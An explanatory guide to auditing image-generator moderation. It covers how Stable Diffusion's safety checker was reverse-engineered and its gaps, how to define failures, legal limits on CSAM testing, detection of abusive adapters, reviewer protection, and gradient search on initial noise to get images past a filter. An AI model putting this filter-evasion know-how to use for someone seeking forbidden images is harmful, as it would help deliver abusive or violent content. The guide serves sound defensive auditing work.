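# Auditing an image generator's moderation by adversarial search: methods, coverage and reporting

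## How image generators are moderated and why auditors search for failures

An image generator is a model that turns a text prompt, and sometimes an input picture, into a new image. The companies that run these models publish content policies, which typically forbid sexual material, graphic violence and some pictures of real people. They enforce these policies partly with moderation filters, which are classifiers that block a request or a finished image. An adversarial search audit tests how well this enforcement works. The auditor uses an optimiser to change the generator's inputs step by step, searching for images that break the policy but still reach the user.

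Even if such images are rare, there can be many of them. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one image in a million slipped past the filters, 4,000 would get through each week, but a tester who tried a few thousand ordinary prompts would probably see none.

### How a diffusion model forms an image

Most published work on these failures concerns diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released openly in August 2022. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe the model's three parts in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and can turn a latent back into a picture. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A denoising network forms the image.

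In training, the developers take the latent of a real picture, mix random noise into it and have the network predict that noise. If ε is the noise they added, z_t the noisy latent at step t and c the encoded caption, training reduces the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖²

averaged over many pictures and noise levels, where ε_θ is the network's prediction.

To make a new image, the sampler starts from an array of purely random numbers, the initial noise. The network estimates the noise in it, the sampler removes some of that estimate, and the loop repeats until a clean latent remains for the autoencoder to turn into pixels. The prompt steers the process through what researchers call guidance. At every step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one with an empty prompt (∅), and the sampler combines them:

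ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) + w · [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t)]

The bracket holds the difference that the prompt makes, and a weight w greater than 1 exaggerates it.

The picture depends on the initial noise as well as the prompt, so an auditor who gets an acceptable picture from a prompt once may get a forbidden one from the same prompt with different noise. Commercial generators may also work differently inside, and an outsider often cannot tell how a product forms its pictures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), for example, describes image generation as embedded in the GPT-4o model itself.

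### Where moderation acts

Developers can moderate the prompt, the generator itself, and the finished picture. A prompt filter checks the text of the request. The simplest kind uses a list of banned words and misses any request that avoids them, while newer ones use a language model to assess the whole request. To moderate the generator itself, developers remove unwanted pictures from the training data, or train the model further so that it avoids forbidden content even when a user asks for it. Finally, an image filter classifies the finished picture.

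Each layer has its own weakness. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) criticises image filters for the computation they require and the unsafe pictures they miss. It also criticises extra training for lowering picture quality and generalising poorly to open-ended prompts. Researchers who propose a new defence have a reason to stress the faults of the old ones, but these faults explain why developers stack the layers. Researchers also place checks inside the generation process. *GuardPaint* (2026) adds a small auditing model to an unchanged generator and turns unsafe pictures into safe alternatives. *InGuard* (2026) grades each encoded prompt, alters the risky ones and checks a rough estimate of the picture before it is complete. On five open models it reached a safety rate of 97.9 to 98.8%, similar to or better than an outer filter,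 with 57.5 to 73.5% less disturbance of harmless requests.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes how a large commercial service combines moderation layers. A language model checks the request before it goes to the generator. A second model then inspects the input text and images, and the finished image. OpenAI tested all the layers together on prompts written to produce violations. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two generators in the release, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe image, 21.9% in a block and 1.09% in an unsafe image that the layers would have let through. OpenAI warns that ordinary traffic differs from this test set.

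The results vary a lot by category. Sexual prompts were blocked 89.1% of the time and produced a safe image 10.4% of the time, while political prompts were blocked 9.2% of the time and produced a safe image 90.4% of the time. Moderation evidently relies almost entirely on blocking for sexual prompts and much less for political ones. A safe image may mean that the generator's training steered it away from the forbidden content or that the prompt was too weak to produce any, and the published figures do not separate the two.

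An auditor tests the generator together with its filters and settings, as deployed on a stated date. Anyone who removes one of these layers has a different system. For example, Boykis points out in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that in 2022, people who downloaded the bare Stable Diffusion model got no filter, while people who ran it through Diffusers, a software library from the company Hugging Face, got one.

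### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the rules of the Diffusers filter, known as the safety checker, from its code. The checker uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures to place a picture and a fitting caption close together in one mathematical space. CLIP turns the finished image into an embedding, 768 numbers that summarize what the image shows. The checker holds 17 stored embeddings, each made from a word or phrase for something to block. It measures the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each stored one, which reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction.

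Every concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. The checker replaces the image with a black one if, for any concept i,

cos(e, c_i) > τ_i − a

where e is the image's embedding, c_i the concept's embedding and τ_i its threshold. The adjustment a is normally zero. Three further embeddings stand for "special care" concepts, and if the image is close enough to any of them, a becomes 0.01, which lowers all 17 thresholds by that amount.

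An image that scores 0.195 against a concept with a threshold of 0.20 passes the checker. If the image also matches a special care concept, the threshold drops to 0.19 and the checker blocks it. The rule does not depend on the policy's wording or on who asked for the picture.

Lower thresholds catch more forbidden images but also more harmless ones, as a comment in the code warns. Boykis ran into this problem when she asked for a picture with dolphins and got a black square. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues (2023) did not use the checker in their experiments because it flagged too many harmless images, though they thought it suitable for warning users.

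### What Rando and colleagues found

The developers published the code but gave the blocked concepts only as embeddings, which cannot be read directly as words. Rando and colleagues recovered the words with a dictionary attack, an old technique for finding a password from its scrambled form. They ran the 10,000 most common English words and several public word lists through the same version of CLIP and compared the results with the stored embeddings. A cosine similarity of 1 meant that they had found the word. They used near misses as hints to guess phrases by hand. The computation took about a minute on a graphics processor that rents for less than a dollar.

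They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. After publication they learned of an obscure online repository that listed the concepts in plain text, which confirmed the reconstruction.

All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex. The three special care concepts described children, and only made the check for sexual content stricter. None of the concepts covered violence or gore, and the checker stopped none of the violent images the researchers generated. Yet the model card for Stable Diffusion, which Boykis quotes, listed "egregious violence and gore" as misuse. A company building a product on the model had no documentation showing that the filter didn't check for either.

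The checker may also miss a small forbidden part of a busy scene, because one embedding summarises the whole picture and that part may barely change it. The researchers suggested checking segments of the picture separately. They also found that the checker wrongly blocked some harmless pictures. With a prompt about Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, which differed only in their random starting point. It blocked none when the prompt was about Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman instead.

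These tests are too small and informal to support an error rate. The finding about violence is better supported because it follows directly from the list of concepts, without any sampling.

The checker is now outdated, and its gaps are poor evidence about current products, but the complaint about documentation remains more relevant. Rando and colleagues asked developers to document their filters openly and to publish known failures. The checker's page, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, has "More information needed" under both developer and licence. In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, with sections on evaluation and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed it as "a rare move" in that field. Auditors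 should still expect to work out much of what a filter covers from the outside.

### What counts as a moderation failure

Moderation fails when the system gives a user an image that breaks the written policy. For example, if the policy forbade pictures of bicycles, generating one would count as a failure only if the system delivered it to the user.

| | System delivers the image | System blocks the image |
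|---|---|---|
| **Image shows a bicycle** | Moderation failure | Correct block |
| **Image shows no bicycle** | Harmless output | Over-blocking |

If the filter blocks a picture of round spectacles because they resemble wheels, it is over-blocking. If a tester asks for a bicycle and the generator draws an empty street, the picture is harmless output, even if the request was hostile. A tester who counts every delivered picture as a success will therefore overstate how often the filter fails. A person or model other than the filter, called the judge, has to decide which category each image belongs in.

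The policy's text defines the rows of the audit table, regardless of what the filter was built to detect. Under Stable Diffusion's model card, a gory image that passed the safety checker was a failure even though the checker had worked as designed. Adjusting the checker's thresholds would not fix this failure, because the checker had no concept for violence.

Blocked requests are harder to place in the table because a request stopped at the prompt leaves no image to judge. OpenAI's column for blocked unsafe generations counts hostile prompts that ended with no image shown, but the generator might have produced harmless images for some of them. The Images 2.5 card gives no over-blocking figure.

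OpenAI did publish one for GPT-4o in 2025, and it shows why the bottom row of the table matters. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system avoided unsafe output in 95.5% of the relevant tests and wrongly refused in 5.9%. When OpenAI added refusals by the chat model, the first figure rose to 97.1%, but wrongful refusals more than doubled to 14.4%. An audit that counted only moderation failures would have recorded the improvement and missed the increase in wrongful refusals.

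### Why ordinary prompts find so little

Let p be the share of ordinary prompts that lead to a moderation failure. If a tester draws n prompts at random, the chance that none of them leads to a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000 and n is 1,000, that chance is about 90%, so the test would usually give the same result as it would for a system with no failures.

In *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and language models as writers of image prompts, a model checked all the generated images for unsafe content and flagged none. The tasks were not meant to provoke violations, so this result is weak evidence that the generators' defences work.

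An optimiser gets information out of the attempts that fail. Write x for the input, which may be the prompt, the initial noise or both, and G(x) for the resulting image. The search then tries to

maximise V(G(x)) subject to F(G(x)) ≤ τ

where V measures how far the image breaks the policy, F is the image filter's score and τ is the score above which it blocks. In the bicycle example, one input might give a single wheel and another a wheel with handlebars. Neither is a bicycle, and a random test would record two harmless outputs. The optimiser gives the second a higher score and tries variations on it next. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the weights of the generator and filter, can calculate which change to the input should raise V; one with black-box access has to compare what the system returns.

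Search guided by scores works only if the scores distinguish better attempts from worse ones. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial systems that combine prompt filters, output filters and safety-trained generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Violations were rare in these systems. Several earlier search methods learn from their own successes, and under strict settings they had almost none to learn from. When the researchers tightened the filter without changing the generator, the success rate of attackers trained on the looser setting fell to near zero.

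Their own method produced human-confirmed violations for up to 13% of its prompts. Earlier methods with reported rates as high as roughly 30% scored near zero under the same judging. An audit that finds no violations can therefore mean that the system is strong or that the search was weak, and the auditor needs a way to tell which. The 13% figure applies to prompts that a search had shaped to cause failures, so it cannot be converted into a rate for ordinary users.

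### Audits, benchmarks and attacks

A fixed benchmark gives every system the same prompts. For example, Schramowski and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with four safer variants by generating ten images for each prompt in the I2P set. Because the prompts stayed the same, differences in the results could be attributed to the model. OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 is also a fixed benchmark, although its prompts are hostile. Developers can fix the known cases in a benchmark and leave similar ones open, and Kharlapenko and colleagues found that prompts that once worked often no longer do. An audit by search adapts to the system being tested and can find failures that nobody has listed, but its failure rates are harder to compare because they depend on the strength of the search.

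An auditor and an attacker may run the same code for different reasons. The attacker wants the forbidden images, or a reliable way to make them, while the auditor wants evidence for judging or repairing the system. Permission also matters. Boykis describes a red team, a term from computer security, as a group authorised to play the attacker.

The third difference is how the results are handled, which varies even among researchers with defensive aims. Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the people who had built the model into Hugging Face's software. They also published the recovered concepts and some of their prompts, because they considered secrecy a poor basis for security. The developers had told them that the words were hidden to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Kharlapenko and colleagues promised to coordinate with the affected companies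 before publication, and withheld their attack prompts, the strategies behind them and the unsafe images. The second approach suits a live service better. Anyone could already run Stable Diffusion without its checker, so publishing a way around it gave attackers fairly little new ability. A prompt that defeats a hosted service's filters, however, may work for every reader until the company repairs them.

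## Setting the scope, permission and legal limits of an audit

Before the search begins, the auditor and whoever commissioned the audit have to agree on what counts as a failure, which system the auditor will test and what the auditor may do to it. They should write these decisions down, because they may be tempted to change them once results come in. The developer can exempt the auditor from its terms of service but not from criminal law, which allows only indirect tests for some kinds of image.

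### Turning a policy clause into a criterion

Many clauses in content policies are too vague for judging individual pictures. Suppose the ban on bicycles reads "Images must not feature bicycles." Two sensible people could disagree about a road marking or a bicycle half hidden by a hedge. An auditor might replace the clause with this criterion:

> An image fails if someone viewing it at normal size can make out a pedal-driven vehicle with two wheels, one behind the other, joined by a frame. Drawings and toys count. A partly hidden bicycle counts if one wheel and part of the frame are visible.

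| Case | Picture | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | A woman rides a bicycle through a park | Fails | Meets every part of the criterion |
| Borderline | A bicycle behind a hedge, with the front wheel and half the frame showing | Fails | Enough of it is visible |
| Borderline | A bicycle symbol painted on a cycle lane | Fails | Drawings count |
| Borderline | Two loose wheels where the generator left out the frame | Passes | Nothing joins the wheels |
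| Negative | A motorcycle | Passes | No pedals |
| Negative | A cycling helmet on a table | Passes | No vehicle |

The developer may object that nobody meant to ban images of cycle-lane markings. Resolving that disagreement before the search is much better than doing so after the auditor has found 40 of these images.

Borderline cases matter more in an adversarial search than in a random test, because the easiest way for the optimiser to raise its score may be to find pictures that only just meet the criterion. The auditor should report these cases separately, so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.

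Definitions can also change the reported detection rate. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, December 2025) tested more than 20 automated methods for finding pictures of children in training data. Its definition included paintings and partial views of a body, and the best method found 94% of the pictures. Another team reported 99.0%, but it left out fictional children and looked only at pictures whose captions contained certain child-related words.

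Few audits can test every clause of a policy. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* recommends choosing tests by risk, starting from how offenders could misuse the system's abilities. The written scope should list the clauses the auditor left out, because readers may otherwise assume the system passed them.

### Choosing the system, the user and the access

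A hosted image service may change during an audit. OpenAI, for example, released Images 2.5 and Images 2.6 in 2026. The auditor should record the model's name, the dates of testing, the interface, the type of account, the country and any safety settings users can change. Ideally the developer freezes one version until testing ends. If it can't, the auditor can send the same small set of prompts every day. A sudden shift in the results suggests that someone has changed the system.

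The auditor must also decide whose misuse to simulate. Creţu and colleagues describe an adversary by three choices: an algorithm T that alters the model, a distribution P of prompts and a distribution Z of initial noise. A user of a hosted service can usually choose only the prompts, while someone who has downloaded the weights can choose all three.

| Whose misuse | What the person can do | What the auditor has to test |
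|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Makes requests without trying to defeat the filters | The whole service, with realistic prompts and default settings |
| Determined user | Rewrites prompts and tries again many times | The whole service, within its limits on accounts and requests |
| Holder of the weights | Retrains the model, picks the noise and removes the filters | The generator without its outer filters |

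Stopping one of these people is weak evidence that the moderation will stop the others. An excellent image filter may stop a determined user of a website but have no effect on someone who runs the model at home. Some companies also sell fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data) for closed models. This gives customers some of the powers of someone who holds the model's weights, so the scope should state whether the audit covers fine-tuning.

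The auditor's access doesn't have to match that of the attackers the audit considers. An auditor can use white-box access to find weaknesses quickly, even when the audit concerns determined users who don't have it. But the auditor must then repeat each failure through the public interface before counting it as one that those users could cause. An auditor with only black-box access can't say much about what someone with the model's weights could do.

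### Setting the budget and the stopping rules

A budget should cover the number of requests, images and human judgements as well as computing time. Creţu and colleagues provide a useful way to think about its size. If r is the chance that one attempt succeeds, they define Q_α as the smallest number of independent attempts, n, for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

so Q_α is the number of attempts an adversary needs to succeed with probability α. If r is 1% and α is 95%, Q_α is 299. If r is 0.1%, it is 2,995. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching a failure as rare as one in a thousand therefore needs about 3,000 images for each criterion and search strategy. The formula assumes that the strategy stays the same throughout. An optimiser that learns from its attempts breaks this assumption, so for such a search the number is only a rough guide.

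The same quantity gives a standard for judging the result. Creţu and colleagues would call a model secure against a given adversary if

t₁ + t₂ · Q_α ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one image, and t_max is a period the developer chooses, such as 20 years. At ten seconds an image, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts. No audit can test that directly, but the calculation makes a developer say how much resistance it is aiming for.

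An auditor who only wants to know whether a failure exists can stop at the first one, but dividing one by the number of attempts then overestimates the failure rate on average. If the true rate is 1%, this estimate averages about 4.7%, because lucky early finds pull it up. To estimate a rate, the auditor should fix the number of attempts in advance and complete them all. Stopping early because the results look good biases the estimate downward.

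If the system produces an image that may be illegal to make or hold, testing has to stop at once, even if some of the budget remains.

### Material that auditors may not produce

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case. AI-made images can show real, identifiable children, and Creţu and colleagues describe the damage to those children's reputations and mental health and the renewed harm to survivors of earlier abuse. The images also take up investigators' time. A test would create the same kind of image that the filter exists to prevent, even if the auditor's intentions were good.

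Auditors can also break the law by accident. In November 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child abuse imagery online, warned that testers risked committing an offence if they accidentally generated criminal imagery.

This risk also affects searches in related categories. A search for adult nudity might drift towards younger-looking people if that raises its score, so it needs hard limits on the subjects of its prompts and an automatic check that halts the run. Some auditors will reasonably decide to leave sexual content out of an open-ended search.

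An auditor also may not aim an optimiser at CSAM, even without looking at the results. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) considered optimising the inputs to their own detection method but decided against it. They feared that optimised inputs might generate CSAM, and that the attempt might count as intent to generate it.

### The law in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union

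British law bans creating and possessing CSAM, however it is made. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that most companies have therefore relied on indirect and imperfect tests. A UK Government policy paper says that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix works.

Parliament has since created a route to lawful testing in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence could apply to investigating whether someone made or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, and to testing whether a tool can produce it. The offences it may cover include making and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or requesting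 a fake intimate image of an adult.

Under section 111, a tester can begin only once regulations have been made and the tester has been authorised. No such regulations seem to have appeared so far, and unless they have, the ordinary offences still apply to auditors at the end of 2026. The UK Government's November 2025 announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, withdraw the authorisation, and make breaching the conditions an offence punishable with a fine.

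Two other sections of the Act matter to auditors. Section 72, which was not yet in force as of August 2026, will make it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Storing a model specialised for this purpose could then be a crime even if nobody runs it, although there are defences for work such as preventing or investigating crime. Section 99, already in force, bans making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images. A developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the consent of the person shown, and an audit of its filters might help show that it did.

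US criminal law on AI-generated CSAM is complicated, but auditors can take little comfort from it. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that one federal statute, section 1466A of title 18, covers computer-generated images only if they are also obscene. Congress added this condition after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on virtual images in 2002. The firm warns that the condition is not a safe harbour for AI images that show no real child. Suriyakumar and colleagues take a stricter view of the law as a whole and treat any attempt to generate CSAM as unlawful, even if it fails and whatever its purpose.

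No federal rule protects companies or researchers who test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Arkansas law has an exception, but it doesn't protect testers from federal prosecution. Proposed changes include a safe harbour from Congress and a Department of Justice letter reassuring testers who follow agreed rules.

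Criminal law in the European Union is mostly national. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) examines Germany, which penalises generating, possessing and distributing CSAM. Directive 2011/93/EU has strongly influenced Germany's rules. Directives work through the laws of the member states, so an auditor cannot assume that an exception in one country applies in another. An audit with servers in one country and reviewers in another needs legal advice on the laws of both.

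An auditor shouldn't assume that the legal protection for outside researchers who report ordinary security flaws also covers making illegal images.

### Testing with a harmless proxy

One lawful substitute is to test a harmless combination of concepts that resembles the forbidden one in some relevant way. Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual content, to study whether developers could prevent AI-made CSAM by removing pictures of children from the training data. Removing known abuse images alone isn't enough, because a generator can combine concepts it learned separately and might draw on both ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content.

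The researchers trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public collections of captioned pictures. They tried several ways of getting each model to draw a child wearing glasses. Human raters decided whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses, estimated the child's age and noted whether it looked like a photograph.

Filtering made the task only slightly harder. An adversary using only prompts needed at most 12 attempts to have a high probability of getting an image of a child wearing glasses, though the children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. An adversary with access to the model's weights could undo nearly all the protection by fine-tuning, and in further experiments fine-tuning could restore the concept even after perfect filtering. Filtering also made the models worse at harmless uses, including drawing playgrounds,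 and drawing young women when the prompt asked for a woman or a mother.

This is good evidence that imperfect filtering leaves a generator able to recombine concepts. However, the figure of 12 attempts is for glasses. It may not carry over to sexual content, which appears in training data at a different rate and which developers treat differently, and nobody can check whether it does without making the forbidden images. A criterion that treats everyone under 18 alike would also hide part of the filter's effect, because it would record a picture of a 16-year-old and one of a 6-year-old as the same result.

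A finished product's moderation filter is not designed to block images of children wearing glasses, so this proxy can test what the generator is able to draw but not whether the filter would stop CSAM. The auditor can build a stand-in filter that does block these images and run the search against it. This shows whether the search method works and whether the general design has weak points, but it does not test the thresholds or training of the real filter.

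A developer could test the real prompt filter on text with the generator disconnected, so that no request could produce a picture. Even this needs legal advice, because some countries also restrict written material about abuse.

### Assessing a model without generating an image

*Evaluation without Generation* presents a procedure that finds models specialised for CSAM without making any images. The paper is by Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, a child safety charity. A WebWire press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, announced the procedure in July 2026.

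The procedure examines adapters, small add-ons for open image generators that people make with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps the generator's original weights W fixed and trains a much smaller change, ΔW = BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. Adapters are cheap to make and easy to share. CivitAI, a model-sharing site, reports that its users train hundreds of thousands of them in a month. Testing that many thoroughly with prompts would be impractical even if it were legal.

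Suriyakumar and colleagues call their method Gaussian probing. They attach the adapter to its base model and feed in arrays of random noise, with no prompt. At each denoising step they record the activity in chosen layers inside the network, and they never pass the result to the part of the model that turns it into pixels. They then average the recordings:

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ)

Here Δ is the adapter, νⱼ is one of m noise arrays, T is the number of denoising steps, and H⁽ᵗ⁾ is the activity at step t. The average works as a fingerprint of how the adapter changes the model. A simple classifier, trained on adapters of known types, sorts new fingerprints into three categories, which are ordinary content, adult sexual content and CSAM.

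They first tested the method on legal material, with 1,000 adapters for ordinary content and 1,000 for adult sexual content. They worried that a classifier might only identify which collection of pictures an adapter came from, rather than the type of content. On two of the three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the fingerprints barely distinguished two collections of the same type but clearly separated ordinary from sexual content. On the third, SDXL 1.0, the classifier seemed to use both the collection and the type of content. A simpler method based on the raw weights depended more on the collection.

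Authorised organisations enabled the researchers to test the method on adapters specialised for CSAM without possessing them. The test covered 18 such adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL 1.0 and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. The comparison group was about 1,000 adapters from CivitAI for ordinary and adult content. The method detected every CSAM adapter.

The paper reports 100% recall, meaning that the method caught every CSAM adapter it was tested on. The press release calls this "100 percent accuracy", but the method also raised false alarms. On FLUX.1-dev, it flagged 4.21% of the ordinary adapters and 1.90% of the adult ones, though the researchers suspect that some of the flagged adult adapters were trained on CSAM. For the other two base models, it flagged under 1% of the ordinary adapters.

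The samples of CSAM adapters are also small. If the true recall were 85%, a test on 18 adapters would still catch all of them about one time in twenty. False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. At the FLUX.1-dev rate, a platform screening 100,000 ordinary adapters would wrongly flag about 4,200, and it could not lawfully check them by generating images. The paper presents the results as evidence that the groups are separable under current conditions and doesn't claim near-perfect detection in use.

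The press release also describes the method too broadly, as determining whether a model can produce CSAM. The method tests only whether someone trained a particular adapter directly on such material. It doesn't cover combinations of adapters, and the researchers leave open whether anything similar would work on a base model. Auditors of a hosted generator could use the method to screen adapters that customers upload, but it would give no evidence about the service's prompt filter or image filter.

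In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute classify adapters from their weights, without running the model. They treat an adapter's main effect as a product, ΔW = γwaᵀ, where a is the cue that switches the adapter on, w is what it adds to the network's output, and γ is its strength. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, recovers the direction of w from the file. The researchers join these directions across layers and train a classifier on them.

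Researchers made 957 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on a single subject such as a kind of bird or a texture. Three hundred of them used faces of different apparent ages. On the faces, a classifier separated children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.976 across all seven subject categories, and its score fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels, as expected.

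The researchers never tested the method on CSAM adapters. It can detect that an adapter was trained on children's faces, but many lawful adapters might be trained on them too. A platform could use the result to decide which files to review, while treating it as weak evidence of a crime. Even so, it may be better than trusting the uploader. Of 63,288 adapters the researchers collected from a large hosting site, only 21% carried detailed training records, and uploaders can write whatever they like in the descriptions.

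Auditors who want to repeat either study have to work out who can hold the sensitive material. Gaussian probing trains its classifier on labelled CSAM adapters, which can themselves be dangerous or illegal to hold. Suriyakumar and colleagues left the adapters with the authorised organisations. Computing and security constraints then limited the researchers to 4 noise arrays for each FLUX.1-dev adapter, compared with 512 for the other models.

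### Storage, deletion and the people who look at the images

Even a lawful audit can produce violent or sexual images and a list of inputs that generate them. Before the search begins, the auditor should decide who may open this material, where it will be stored and when it will be deleted. It is best to store the images and the working inputs separately, since most reviewers need only the images and most engineers need only the inputs. The deletion plan should list automatic backups, thumbnails and copies held by an outside labelling company, which are easy to forget.

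Once audit data is deleted, other researchers can no longer check the work. Suriyakumar and colleagues accepted this limitation. They screened their adult pictures for CSAM with Thorn's detection software, and promised to delete both the pictures and the adapters trained on them when the paper appeared. They also acknowledged that the collection might still contain intimate pictures of adults who had never consented. Africa and colleagues reduced this problem from the start by using synthetic faces for their age tests.

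Before testing, the auditor should agree a separate procedure for suspected CSAM with a lawyer. Staff who find a suspected image should stop the run, close off access and call the person named in the procedure. They shouldn't copy the image, send it to a colleague for a second opinion or decide for themselves whether to delete it, because even a well-meant step may be an offence or may destroy evidence.

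Reviewers need protection as well. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that evaluating harmful outputs can be a serious psychological burden and that people with the right expertise may be scarce. Adversarial search probably makes the burden worse, because a successful search gives reviewers the worst pictures an optimiser could find, often in many similar versions, whereas random outputs are mostly harmless.

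The British testing scheme should eventually produce official standards. AISI plans to work with the Home Office and outside experts on researchers' wellbeing, limits on testing and safeguards against leaks. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) also reports plans for an expert group on these matters.

Until then, auditors have to set their own rules. The simplest way to protect reviewers is to show them fewer images. Three reviewers who each judge a sample of 500 images make 1,500 viewings, compared with 60,000 if each judged all 20,000 images from a search. Software can remove near-duplicates first, and a calibrated automatic judge can handle most of the rest. Reviewers can start with small, blurred or grey versions and open the full image only when the criterion requires it. They should know in advance what categories they will see, work in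 short sessions, have access to counselling, and be able to refuse a category or stop for the day without giving a reason.

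## Searching with gradients through the generator and the filter

An auditor with white-box access can calculate how a small change to each input would alter the filter's score, then change all the inputs at once in the direction that lowers it. In *AdjointDPM*, Pan, Liew and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to the initial noise of a diffusion model and called it "security auditing". The audit was only one demonstration in a paper about computing gradients with less memory, but it has the main parts of a white-box audit, and other such audits can easily share its weak points.

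### What the search maximises

The auditor starts with a prompt c that asks for forbidden content and an array of initial noise z_T. The generator G turns these into an image, which the filter F blocks. The auditor then keeps the prompt and the model fixed and looks for a change to the noise, δ, that gets a similar image through. In slightly simplified notation, Pan and colleagues

maximise L(c, F(G(z_T + δ, c))) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ β for every i

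where L measures the distance between the forbidden concept and the filter's output, and β is the most that any single number in the noise may change.

Pan and colleagues set the bound to keep the new image visually similar to the blocked one. Only this bound and the fixed prompt preserve the forbidden content. L rises when the filter's output moves away from the concept, so producing a harmless picture can also raise L. The objective lacks the term V from the general search formula, which would penalise removing the content.

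### A worked example

Suppose a bicycle filter reduces each image to two features, f₁ and f₂, and computes

score = 0.6 f₁ − 0.8 f₂

The filter blocks any image that scores above 0.40. One picture of a bicycle has the features (0.5, −0.2), so it scores 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46 and the filter blocks it.

The gradient of the score gives its rate of change with respect to each feature, here (0.6, −0.8). To lower the score, the optimiser reduces the first feature and raises the second. Changing each by 0.1 gives (0.4, −0.1) and a score of 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32, so the system now delivers the image.

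This is a moderation failure only if an independent judge still finds a bicycle in the picture. The score would also be 0.32 if the bicycle had turned into a park bench, and the filter would then have been right to let the picture through.

In a real system, the auditor can change the features only through the generator. Suppose raising the first noise number by 1 raises f₁ by 1, and raising the second by 1 raises f₁ by 0.5 and f₂ by 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the noise is 0.6 for the first number and 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.5 for the second. Lowering the first noise number by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 gives the features (0.45, −0.1) and a score of 0.35. The image still passes, but by a smaller margin than when the optimiser could change the features directly.

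Gradients help more as the number of inputs grows. The noise array for a 512-pixel Stable Diffusion image has 16,384 numbers. If a score depended equally on all of them, changing each by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the gradient would shift the score 128 times as far as a typical change of the same size with random signs. This is because the total effect of aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while that of random changes, which partly cancel, typically grows with its square root.

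A real generator isn't linear, so the gradient is accurate only for small changes. The optimiser therefore takes a small step, generates a new image, recalculates the gradient and repeats, clipping any number that exceeds the bound.

### Why ordinary backpropagation runs out of memory

Software normally computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. This requires the values that each layer of the network produced on the forward pass, so the software keeps them in memory. A diffusion sampler runs the whole network at every denoising step, and each run adds another set of values to store.

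*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that backpropagating through only five denoising steps needed up to 25 GB of memory for a 2 GB model that makes 256-pixel images. At that rate, 30 steps would need around 140 GB.

One remedy is gradient checkpointing. The software keeps only some of the intermediate results, such as the latent at each step, and recomputes the others when it needs them. This takes longer but gives the same gradient.

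### How the adjoint method works

Pan and colleagues used a different remedy, the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous path. The latent z changes with time t according to

dz/dt = s(z, t)

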